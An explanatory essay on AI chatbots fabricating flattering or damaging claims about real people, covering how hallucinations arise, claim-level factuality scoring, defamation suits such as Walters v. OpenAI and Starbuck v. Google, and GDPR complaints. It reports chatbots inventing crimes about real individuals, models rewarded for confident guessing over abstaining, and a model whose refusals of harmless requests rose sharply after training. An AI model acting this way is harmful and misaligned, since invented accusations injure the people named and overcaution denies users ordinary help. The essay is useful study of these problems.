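# Flattering and damaging fabrications about people by AI models

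## What a fabricated claim about a person is and whom it can hurt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, sometimes state false things about real people. These claims can be flattering, such as a prize the person never won, or damaging, such as a crime the person never committed. Researchers usually call both "hallucination", a term that also covers made-up legal precedents and miscounted letters. They have not settled whether models produce false praise more readily than false blame, or whether to treat the two alike when counting a model's errors.

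Take an imaginary case. Helen Marsh teaches chemistry in a small town, and a parent at her school asks a chatbot who she is. The answer reads:

> Helen Marsh, born in 1971, grew up in Northfield and has a degree in chemistry. She has taught the subject at Northfield School since 1999, and she runs the choir and coaches the chess team. She has won the county's Teacher of the Year award and has a conviction for theft.

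Most of this is right, but Marsh was born in 1974, she has never won the award, and no court has convicted her of anything.

Each of the three errors is a fabrication: a specific false claim that a model states as fact without support. This definition excludes vague praise such as "a dedicated teacher", which nobody can check, and falsehoods that a model copies accurately from a newspaper report. The claim must also be false, not just missing from the checker's reference. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) documents how often automated graders mark down correct answers because they contain details that a short reference answer leaves out.

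Marsh is the subject, the person the claims are about. A third party is anyone else who relies on a claim or is harmed by it, such as an employer or a rival applicant for the same job. A claim's valence is whether it would raise, lower or not change a typical reader's opinion of the subject. The award is a flattering fabrication, the conviction is a damaging one, and the birth year is neutral.

### How a model comes to state falsehoods

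Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which teaches it to continue any passage plausibly. Spellings and national capitals recur constantly in that text, so the plausible continuation is nearly always true. But no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has been through only this first stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

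Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer when its confidence was low. Penalties for wrong answers can remove the advantage of guessing, but most popular benchmarks have none.

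This is a particular problem for little-known people, since most facts about them are one-off facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. Of the 150 claims they extracted, 45 were false. GPT-4 is now an old model, so this rate should not be assumed to hold for current ones. Farquhar and colleagues mainly wanted to detect errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. An accusation of this kind may not appear the next time someone asks, which makes it hard for the subject to discover it, let alone prove it was made.

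### How researchers check a biography

Grading a whole biography as right or wrong says little, because truth and error sit side by side, often in one sentence. The standard remedy comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information and that a checker can test separately, and then looked each one up in a trusted source. The score is the text's factual precision, the share of its atomic claims that the source supports:

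$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

Here *y* is the text, *A<sub>y</sub>* is the list of its atomic claims and *C* is the source. The bracketed term is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's overall score is the average over the prompts it answers, so abstentions are not counted. The formula does not account for true things that a text omits.

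Min and colleagues tried this on people. They drew 183 names with Wikipedia pages, asked three systems for a biography of each, and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from the search engine PerplexityAI. Those figures are out of date, but two patterns in them are relevant to Marsh. The share of supported claims fell steeply for rarer names, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and it also fell towards the end of a text.

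The biography of Marsh splits into ten atomic claims: her birth year, where she grew up, her degree, her subject, her school, her starting year, the choir, the chess team, the award and the conviction. A checker who knows the truth confirms seven of them, so factual precision is 70%. Deleting either the conviction or the birth year raises the score by the same amount, to seven out of nine, or about 78%. Min and colleagues list the equal weight of all atomic claims among their assumptions.

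Their successors have kept that assumption while changing nearly everything else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes the main developments. SAFE, a 2024 method, extended the approach beyond biographies and added a step that resolves vague references, so that "she" becomes "Helen Marsh" before the claim is checked. VeriScore, from the same year, extracts only claims that could in principle be verified, using the surrounding sentences as context. It also gives credit for coverage. But according to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), its precision term is still the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

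More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *ElementCheck* that breaking sentences into pieces adds noise and removes context, so they check simple sentences whole and split only those with a complicated structure. In Marsh's case, the award and the conviction share a sentence, and a single refuted element is enough to mark a sentence as refuted, so the praise and the accusation would count as one error. Finer splitting can inflate the count instead: if the chatbot had added a year, a court and a sum of money to the theft, a splitter might have counted four false claims rather than one. The penalty would then depend on the amount of invented detail, so it would be larger for a prize described in detail than for a conviction mentioned without any.

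In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how little one grave error changes an answer's overall score. They collected answers to 6,733 queries and had a model falsify the most important fact in each. For open-ended requests, including biographies, the average FActScore fell from 83.6% to 78.8%. Their own metrics separately assess the claims that matter most for answering the question. That helps a good deal when a question has one answer but much less with a biography, where, they note, nobody has established whether occupation, accomplishments or birthplace matters most. A claim's importance to the question also differs from the harm it can do. Marsh's supposed conviction is irrelevant to a parent who wants to know who teaches chemistry, but it is the one claim that could end her career.

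Claims about private people are also harder to check. FActScore measures whether a source supports a claim, which is close to measuring truth only when the source is thorough. Min and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. His Wikipedia page mentions no donations, but he may well have made some. Marsh has no Wikipedia page, so all ten claims would fail a check against Wikipedia, including the true ones. Newer checkers search the open web, and many can answer "not enough information", but for someone like her they would probably give that answer for both the chess team claim and the theft claim.

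### Who can lose by a false claim

The most obvious victim of a fabricated accusation is the person it is about. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as having murdered his sons, while correctly giving his home town and the number of his sons. According to the complaint over the output, this mix of real and invented detail was the danger, and his private life could suffer if the output reached people in his community. The harm described was therefore mostly potential. A lawyer who spoke to Fortune thought defamation would be hard to prove, since the defence could question whether anyone should take a chatbot's statement as fact.

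Many people believe these answers, and the wording gives them little reason not to. In the tests behind *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedges were also a poor guide to accuracy, since answers without one were still wrong 40% of the time, compared with 64% for answers with one. The parent who asked about Marsh is strictly speaking a third party, but unlike other third parties, she sees the answer first and may act on it before anyone else knows it exists. Sometimes the person asking is also the subject and can usually spot the error.

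Other third parties may never see the conversation. If a head teacher hires Marsh partly because of the award, the school has relied on a falsehood and the runner-up has lost a job because of it, and neither has reason to suspect it. Documented examples of this kind of loss are scarce. The closest are in Al-Sibai's *If You Ask AI Who You're Married To*, which found that ChatGPT and Gemini readily invented spouses for real people, while Claude mostly declined to answer. One invented marriage was between two of Al-Sibai's colleagues, who are both married to other people. Their real spouses are third parties, though Al-Sibai treats the story as comedy and reports no damage.

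Fabricated claims can also damage the public record, the reference works, news reports and web pages that everyone else draws on. A falsehood there reaches readers who never used a chatbot. The Irish journalist Fintan O'Toole (2025), who has one wife and no daughters, collected the wives and daughters that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews had given him. He traces some of the errors to simple confusion, for instance with the actor Peter O'Toole. Another false marriage, to the writer Dervla Murphy, had been on Wikipedia until the year before, though nothing indicates that a model put it there. While it was there, a chatbot that repeated it would have had a source, and a checker that relied on Wikipedia would have marked the claim as supported. Models also reproduce errors from their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a model can later repeat a fabrication that someone pasted into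 a web page, and the page can be mistaken for evidence.

### The same words, different readers

Whether a fabrication is flattering or damaging can depend on who reads it, so the distinction is less firm than the labels on Marsh's three errors make it look. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, asked ChatGPT for biographies of himself and his friends. It invented some degrees and prizes, and gave nearly everyone a spouse and two children, including a woman who had recently divorced. Zuckerman counted "married with two children" among what he called the upgrades, because online biographies lean towards contented families. A stranger would read the phrase as neutral or mildly favourable, and a conservative employer might warm to it. The woman herself could find it painful, and a man she had just started seeing might conclude that she was hiding a husband. When Zuckerman challenged the claim,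 ChatGPT generated a reply acknowledging that she had announced the divorce on her blog.

Similarly, the false claim that two of Al-Sibai's colleagues are married is dull to outsiders but suggestive to anyone who knows their real spouses. Even a conviction can be flattering or damaging depending on the reader, since an arrest at a protest recommends a person to some readers and disqualifies her with others. Defining valence by a typical reader's reaction classifies most claims well enough to count them. But some claims that raters would call neutral do real harm in one particular setting, and no list of claims sorted by topic will identify them.

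How much harm an error does depends on the setting. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that the value of a response depends on context and is partly subjective. Anyone who scores models on what they write about people therefore has to choose harm weights, which set how much each false claim adds to a model's total penalty. Giving every claim a weight of one is also a choice. One position is that damaging fabrications should weigh more than flattering ones, another is that all false claims should weigh the same, and a third is that flattering fabrications are underrated and deserve more weight than they now get.

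## The case for counting damaging fabrications more heavily

Suppose Helen Marsh applies for jobs at two schools, and both head teachers ask a chatbot about her. One head reads about the false award and hires her, while the other reads about the false conviction and turns her down. If the chatbot's two answers are otherwise identical, they have the same factual precision.

On the first of the three positions, the second answer is far worse and a score should reflect that, mainly because of the size of the loss. The award may get Marsh a job she would otherwise have missed, but the conviction loses her one and will probably harm her in other ways too. If people in a small town come to think a teacher is a thief, she may lose her current job and some of her friends. If the invented crime is violent or sexual, she may also be in danger.

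The head teacher chose to use a chatbot and could have checked its answer, but Marsh agreed to nothing and had no chance to object. She may also never find out what the chatbot said. The head will probably mention an invented award at the interview, where Marsh can correct it. But if the chatbot invents a theft conviction, the head may not invite her, and she will assume that there were stronger applicants.

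The argument also needs it to be true that nobody else gains as much as the victim loses. At first sight this looks wrong. If the conviction costs Marsh the job, another applicant gets it, just as the award would have taken the job from another applicant. As far as that one post goes, the two errors are mirror images. The difference lies in what happens afterwards. An applicant who loses to the false award has missed one job and can apply for the next with her reputation intact. Marsh may meet the accusation again whenever an employer asks a chatbot about her or hears the rumour, and nobody gains anything from her lost standing or her fear. (Whether accusations also outlast a correction for longer than praise does is a separate, empirical question.)

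The claim is that damaging fabrications are typically worse than flattering ones, by some unspecified amount. There are exceptions, such as an invented parking fine, which matters less than an invented medical degree.

### What a defamation claim requires

Defamation law is the oldest developed version of this position. It lets a person sue over a false statement that injures their reputation. In Georgia, according to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), a plaintiff must show that a false statement of fact reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault to the required degree, and that the plaintiff is entitled to damages. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) lists five elements: a defamatory statement, publication, reference to the plaintiff, the recipient's understanding that the statement is defamatory,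 and injury. "Publication" means only that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement, so a single chatbot user is enough. If Marsh asks about herself and nobody else sees the answer, there is no publication.

A defamatory statement must lower the subject's reputation because reputation is what defamation law protects. Damages compensate for a loss, and a person whom others wrongly admire has not suffered one. Courts consider how a reasonable reader would understand the words, which is close to the definition of valence used here. A scoring rule based on defamation law would give both the false award and the wrong birth year a harm weight of zero.

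The law also treats some damaging statements as more serious than others. Many American states recognise defamation per se, under which the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss if the statement falls into certain categories. Traditionally these are accusations of a serious crime, a loathsome disease, unfitness for one's profession and sexual misconduct. Marsh's invented conviction would fall into the first category. Other places have no such list. Tennessee's courts do not presume damages, and *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that a claimant in England and Wales must show serious harm to reputation under the Defamation Act 2013.

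The required degree of fault depends on the subject. A private person like Marsh usually has to show negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Since the US Supreme Court's decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures have had to show "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence and, if the defendant is a company, must prove it of the particular people responsible for the publication. One justification for the higher standard is that public figures can answer back. The same reasoning suggests that a false accusation should weigh more when its subject has no audience.

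### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2025, a Georgia court issued one of the first rulings on a false accusation by a chatbot. Two years earlier, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights news site, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and had already read its press release about the case. When he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, it summarized them accurately. He then started a new chat and gave it only a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not access the internet or read documents, but after Riehl tried repeatedly, it produced a summary.

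According to that summary, the foundation was accusing its treasurer and chief financial officer, Mark Walters, of embezzling its money. Walters is a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports that Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and that he never published it. OpenAI told the court that Riehl and Walters, who had been friends for more than a decade, later tried to reproduce the error, and that there was no evidence it ever recurred.

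Walters sued, and Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out her three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim.

The first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory in Georgia only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way. Riehl had seen the message about internet access, a notice that the model's knowledge stopped at a certain date, and several general disclaimers. He also admitted that he knew the output was false.

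Her second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, or that OpenAI had done less, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however much care it took, which is strict liability rather than negligence. She also held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to show actual malice, and that he had no evidence of it.

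The third ground was damages. Walters conceded in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any loss. He argued that the court should presume damages because the output accused him of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. Georgia law also barred punitive damages because Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

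The accusation was serious, but it reached only one reader, who knew both the subject and the lawsuit and did not believe it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case too weak to offer much guidance. He adds that no suit of this kind can succeed if disclaimers like OpenAI's are always sufficient. He also notes that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard by which a court would judge it. Tedone expects the first ground to become harder to defend as people come to rely on chatbots at work and at home.

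A general disclaimer would do little to protect Marsh. It applies equally to her chemistry degree and her conviction, so it gives the parent no reason to doubt one more than the other. The parent, unlike Riehl, also has no court papers to check the answer against.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in October 2025. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he had earlier brought a similar suit against Meta and later dropped it. The account in Adams's opinion of 24 July 2026 comes from his complaint, which she had to accept as true at that stage.

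The complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several accuse Starbuck of sexual assault, including one that says he had been accused of raping a minor. Others say he was convicted of assault and of violating a restraining order, or that he shot a man in the leg. Some mention an ex-wife who does not exist. Four say he was at the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google did not argue that any of this was true. A complaint contains only statements that a plaintiff can sue over, so the list cannot show whether the same tools also invented praise for him.

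Starbuck says he had warned Google well before then. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Bard, a chatbot Google later merged into Gemini, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him about it, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and was resigning. He wrote to the company twice more in July and August 2025, and its legal department received both letters before the first of the 22 statements appeared.

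Google asked the court to dismiss the case before either side had gathered evidence. In Delaware, a complaint survives such a request if success is possible, even if improbable. Adams refused the request in full.

| Google's argument | Adams's answer | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| Starbuck does not say who received the statements, and Google's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from relying on them. | He describes the recipients in enough detail for now, and the court does not know which warnings they saw. | Who read which statement, and what difference the warnings made |
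| He alleges no facts that show actual malice. | His notices to Google and the chatbot's supposed admission of bias make malice possible. | Whether the people responsible at Google knew that the statements were false |
| Tennessee law applies and requires him to allege damage. | He alleges emotional distress, which is enough in Tennessee. | Which state's law applies, and how much harm the statements did |

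Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams pointed out that Cason had decided that case on evidence about what Riehl saw and knew, and that she had no such evidence yet. The law differs too, since a Delaware plaintiff does not have to prove that the recipient believed the statement. She did not rule on whether a chatbot's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can.

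Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot's own outputs. To show that other people received the statements, he cites an output according to which Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. To show malice, he cites another that attributed the AI's errors to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the chatbot about this while distrusting it about everything else. Adams called the bias theory sensational but held that she could not reject it without evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) repeats her word for it. Outside a courtroom, both outputs are weak evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to other users' conversations or to its makers' motives. Both may be further fabrications, this time about Google.

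Starbuck also says that a woman asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and another person told him they believed he had been at the Capitol. He fears an attack on his family, and police had recently arrested someone for threatening to kill him. The opinion does not connect that threat to anything a chatbot wrote. Still, if his account is right, at least one stranger believed a false accusation against him, which did not happen in *Walters*.

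News outlets do not appear to have reported any later ruling in the case by early December 2026. Courts in Germany have gone further. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) describes a judgment that held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because the court considered them Google's own words. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google was contesting that ruling by mid-June. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that by late October a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. The first judgment concerned false claims about companies, so it does not settle how a court would treat a private person's claim.

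### A developer's test for false accusations

At least one developer looks for damaging fabrications before it releases a model. Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), the technical report on version 1.5, describes a manual check called "private person defamation". The check addresses the risk that a user looks up a real person and gets partly wrong, prejudicial information.

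In one part of the check, testers used a two-step prompt to see whether the model would go along with a lawsuit that never happened. In the other, they looked for biographies that mixed false claims with enough correct detail to identify a private person, the combination described in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint against OpenAI. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, the last because it has relatively little training text.

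The model almost always rejected the invented lawsuit in English, German, French and Italian, but not in Serbian. Results for the biography requests varied widely with the language and the name. The model refused the vast majority of these requests, and the biographies it did write either had disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person. Xu and colleagues give no figures for any language, so it is unknown how much worse the model did in Serbian. They judged it better than comparable open models and did not hold back its release.

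The refusals may have little to do with defamation. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, the smaller of the two Apertus models refused 3.6% of prompts after the first stage of its later training and 81.5% at the end. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that some of those prompts deserve a refusal, so only the trend is meaningful. A model that declines most questions about private people will rarely accuse them of anything, but it will also decline harmless questions, such as a parent asking who teaches chemistry.

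The lawsuit test has no flattering counterpart, such as a prompt about a prize the person never won. The biography test could have found false praise, but Xu and colleagues were looking for errors that could harm the subject. They list the tests under "defamation", one of the standard hazards in a published taxonomy of AI risks, so the legal category has already influenced what developers test for.

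### What the law's silence on praise shows

False praise can do harm even when no one can sue for defamation. Only the person a statement is about can sue, and false praise usually harms someone else. The runner-up who loses a job because of Marsh's false award has no defamation claim, and neither does the school, because the statement was not about them. Other areas of law, most obviously fraud, do cover statements that make someone or something look better than it is. Data protection rules and "false light" claims also apply to some falsehoods about people that don't damage their reputation.

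Judges also have reasons for restraint that do not apply to benchmark designers. A defamation ruling can cost a publisher a lot of money, and if every honest mistake led to one, people would stop publishing true things as well. That is the main reason for the actual malice rule, and Cason had a similar worry about strict liability for chatbots. A benchmark score carries no such penalty, so its designer can count the accusation against Walters as a serious error even though OpenAI was right to win the case, and a false award as an error even though no court would hear a complaint about it.

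A heavy penalty for false accusations also discourages a model from making true ones. A model that is unsure whether a politician's conviction is real can avoid the penalty by leaving it out, and if the conviction is real, voters don't learn something they ought to know. This can happen even if the score penalises only false claims, much as courts accept truth as a defence, because the model has to decide what to include before anyone checks it. The larger the penalty, the more true accusations the model will withhold.

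One can still argue that developers have limited time and should spend it on the gravest harms first. Manual checks like the one on Apertus are slow. That one covered two kinds of error in five languages and still left a known gap in Serbian. If a team can fix only one problem before release, it seems better to choose invented lawsuits than invented prizes. This is a good argument for working on damaging fabrications first, but it does not show that false praise should have a weight of zero.

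Even the choice of which kind of fabrication to work on first depends on how many of each could be prevented. Suppose a month's effort could prevent either 100 false accusations or 5,000 false awards. Starting with the accusations makes sense only if the average false accusation does more than 50 times as much harm as the average false award. The claim that Holmen murdered his sons might well do that much harm, but an invented speeding fine would not.

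## The case for counting every false claim alike

The second position is that a factuality score should count Helen Marsh's wrong birth year and invented award as fully as her invented conviction. If the score were weighted by harm, the birth year would count for almost nothing and the award for little more. People who hold the second position can agree that the conviction would hurt her most, but they think the score should only record how often a model states falsehoods about people as fact.

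Part of the case is that anyone who describes Marsh to others owes her accuracy, even when an error would suit her. She did not ask for the award, and once people have heard of it, she must either deny winning it or go along with it.

Weighting claims by harm also requires someone to sort them into praise and blame, and benchmark designers have no special authority to do that. If a model generates a false claim that Marsh is gay, marking it as damaging endorses the prejudice that makes it damaging, but marking it as neutral ignores the harm it might do her in a hostile town. Raters in different countries or decades would disagree about such claims, so the same biography could get different scores.

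Flattering and damaging fabrications both show that a model is unreliable. A model has no more basis for an invented award than for an invented conviction, and a reader who catches either one has the same reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Some fabrications change with the random seed, so chance may determine which kind appears in a test. Suppose two models each make 100 false claims about people, of which two are accusations for the first model and four for the second. If each accusation has a harm weight of 50 and every other claim has a weight of one, the totals are 198 and 296. The second model scores about 50% worse because it made two more accusations, and another run might reverse the order.

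But this is mainly a reason to run longer tests. If the same gap persisted over thousands of questions, it would matter a lot to the extra people accused. The reliability argument also depends on false awards and false accusations coming from the same fault. If a developer has trained a model specifically not to accuse people, its false awards are a poor guide to how often it will invent a crime.

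### Accuracy under the GDPR

European data protection law comes closest to treating all false claims about people alike. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, including a birth date, an award or a conviction. Binns and Edwards (2024) explain how the rules might apply to chatbots in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*.

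Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to process personal data must keep the data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased in certain circumstances. Someone who asks for a correction need not show that the error harmed her reputation or that anyone else saw it. A flattering error still makes the data inaccurate. Accuracy does depend on what the data are for, since an old address is correct in a record of where someone used to live.

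A clickbait website quoted Binns on whether a computer-generated Hagrid could replace the actor in the Harry Potter films. He did not recall saying the words, and the site described him as a professor at Cambridge, though he teaches at Oxford. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the passage. The quote does not insult him, so a libel claim would have to rest on his association with a dubious website. Under the accuracy principle, however, the wrong university is an error in its own right. Binns and Edwards add that someone in his position would probably rather stop the model from repeating the falsehood than win a small award of damages.

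Regulators and scholars disagree about whether these rights apply to what a model contains. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model contains fragments of words and the statistical links between them, which are not information about anyone. Binns and Edwards reply that a linguistic pattern can be information about a person, such as the link between "2008 US Presidential Election winner" and "Obama". They concede that the commissioner may be right about people with no online presence. If a model has only learned that people with a certain first name or surname are often described as liars, its statement that "Mia Müller has lied" may not refer to any particular Mia Müller. This is a problem for private people like Marsh, about whom a model has learned little. Her best answer would be that the school, the choir and the chess team in her biography identify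 only her.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, has tried twice to enforce the accuracy principle against OpenAI. It filed the first complaint with Austria's regulator in April 2024, on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for him, and according to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not correct the error. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the company said it could only block certain prompts.

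The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. Fortune reports that he asked ChatGPT who he was. Besides the two murders, the answer included false claims that he had tried to murder a third son and had been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Because Holmen was asking about himself, that answer alone would not count as publication in defamation law. The accuracy principle does not require publication, and noyb's *Complaint* (2025) alleges a breach of Article 5(1)(d).

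So noyb relies on the same duty in both cases, though one error is a wrong birth date and the other is a false accusation of murder. But it describes them differently. Its summary of the second case calls the output defamatory, and Holmen said he feared that someone might read the story and believe it. The legal argument doesn't depend on either point, but the wrong birth date probably wouldn't attract as much attention.

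Neither case had produced a decision when noyb last updated its public records. The Austrian regulator first tried conciliation between Schrems and OpenAI. It warned that if this failed, the complaint would go to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb objected to the transfer, but its *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The complaint was still pending that December. Holmen's complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing.

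ChatGPT has since stopped repeating the murder story, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's access to web search, according to heise online. noyb also wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Binns and Edwards explain that this is difficult because an engineer can check an ordinary database's limited set of queries and answers, but people can word a question to a chatbot in endless ways, and the model picks its next words partly at random. A filter on a name is easier to build, but it blocks true statements along with false ones. In 2023, the privacy consultant Alexander Hanff found that ChatGPT was telling people he was dead, and by his account OpenAI responded by blocking prompts that mentioned him.

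### Spahn v. Julian Messner

The best-known American case about false praise concerns Warren Spahn, then a star baseball pitcher for the Milwaukee Braves. Milton Shapiro wrote a children's book about him, *The Warren Spahn Story*, and the publisher, Julian Messner, sold about 16,000 copies without Spahn's consent. Spahn sued under a New York privacy statute that forbids using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written permission.

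The trial judge, Markowitz, found errors on almost every subject the book covered. The book credited Spahn with a Bronze Star he had never received. It said he ran into an enemy barrage at the Remagen bridge in Germany, urged his men on and left on a stretcher, but he could still walk after treatment. It also described him surprising his fiancée at her front door and swinging her round in his arms, when in fact he had phoned ahead and she had met his train.

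Shapiro admitted that he had never interviewed Spahn, his family or any player who knew him. He had worked from newspaper and magazine articles and invented the dialogue. The Army had told him that Spahn did not earn the Bronze Star, although it added that its records were not absolutely accurate and that Spahn had probably won it if he said so. Spahn had never said so, but Shapiro still wrote that he had won it. Markowitz called the invented heroics an "embarrassing distortion". He banned further sales and awarded Spahn $10,000.

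New York's highest court upheld the decision in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.* (1966). Judge Keating wrote that the law protects factual reports about newsworthy people because they serve the public, but that it does not protect fiction presented as biography.

The US Supreme Court then narrowed the statute in *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967), which a family brought over a magazine article linking a new play to their own experience as hostages. The Court held that New York could not punish false reports on newsworthy matters without proof of actual malice, the standard from *Sullivan*. In May 1967, in *Julian Messner, Inc., et al. v. Spahn*, the Court set aside Spahn's victory and sent the case back to New York for reconsideration.

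Spahn won again, by four votes to two. The publisher argued that children's biographies need lively scenes, and that invented dialogue is acceptable if it is based on probable facts. Keating (1967), in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc*, answered that Shapiro had done too little research to use that defence even if the court accepted it. Since Shapiro knew he was making things up, the case also met the new standard. The same court, the New York Court of Appeals, denied the publisher's last motion in *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc* (1969).

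The two dissenters disagreed that falsehood is enough. Judge Bergan wrote that fiction about a public figure, "if not actually damaging, is not actionable". He wanted the statute to protect a willing public figure against fiction only if it had hurt him or was designed to. Under that rule, a public figure would normally have no claim over an invented medal.

Spahn's victory is weaker support for equal counting than it first appears. The book was admiring overall, but some of its inventions were unflattering. It described him as "obviously on the verge of a breakdown" and implied that he cared more about his own career than about his team. In one scene, he and a doctor discussed whether his injury had caused his father's collapse. Markowitz also objected to the intrusion into Spahn's family life and the commercial use of Spahn's name, and found that the book had caused Spahn humiliation and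 mental anguish. The judgment does not show whether Spahn would have won over the medal alone. In 1967 Keating required the falsification to be "material and substantial", which would probably exclude a single wrong birth year.

### False light

Many American states let people sue over some false statements that are not defamatory, under a rule called false light. SeltzerWiki's *False Light and Publicity* reproduces the standard definition from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that definition, a defendant is liable for publicity that puts someone before the public in a false light if a reasonable person would find the false impression highly offensive and the defendant acted with actual malice.

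False praise can in principle qualify, because the statement need not lower anyone's opinion of the subject. A pacifist might well find it highly offensive to read in a newspaper that he had killed a dozen soldiers, even if most readers admired him for it. The rule protects a person's interest in not having to live with a false public identity, and Marsh has a similar claim on anyone who describes her.

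False light claims have considerable limits, though. The Digital Media Law Project's *False Light* explains that the statement must reach a wide audience, while in defamation one other reader is enough. A single chatbot answer to a parent would fail that test. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes false light as a claim for unflattering portrayals and notes that several states have rejected it altogether. The Tennessee Supreme Court accepted it in *Charmaine West, et al. v. Media General Convergence, Inc, et al* (2001).

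It would also be hard to argue that Marsh's award meets the requirement of serious offence, and her birth year certainly would not. So false light supports only part of the case for equal counting. Courts can take a falsehood seriously even when it doesn't damage anyone's reputation, but they still ask how badly it would upset a reasonable person.

### Honesty rules for models

Developers' own rules for their models treat honesty as separate from harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, introduced a new version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. The new version's five core values include honesty and minimizing harm. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the honesty value requires a model to be truthful about its own knowledge, actions and uncertainty.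 Minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

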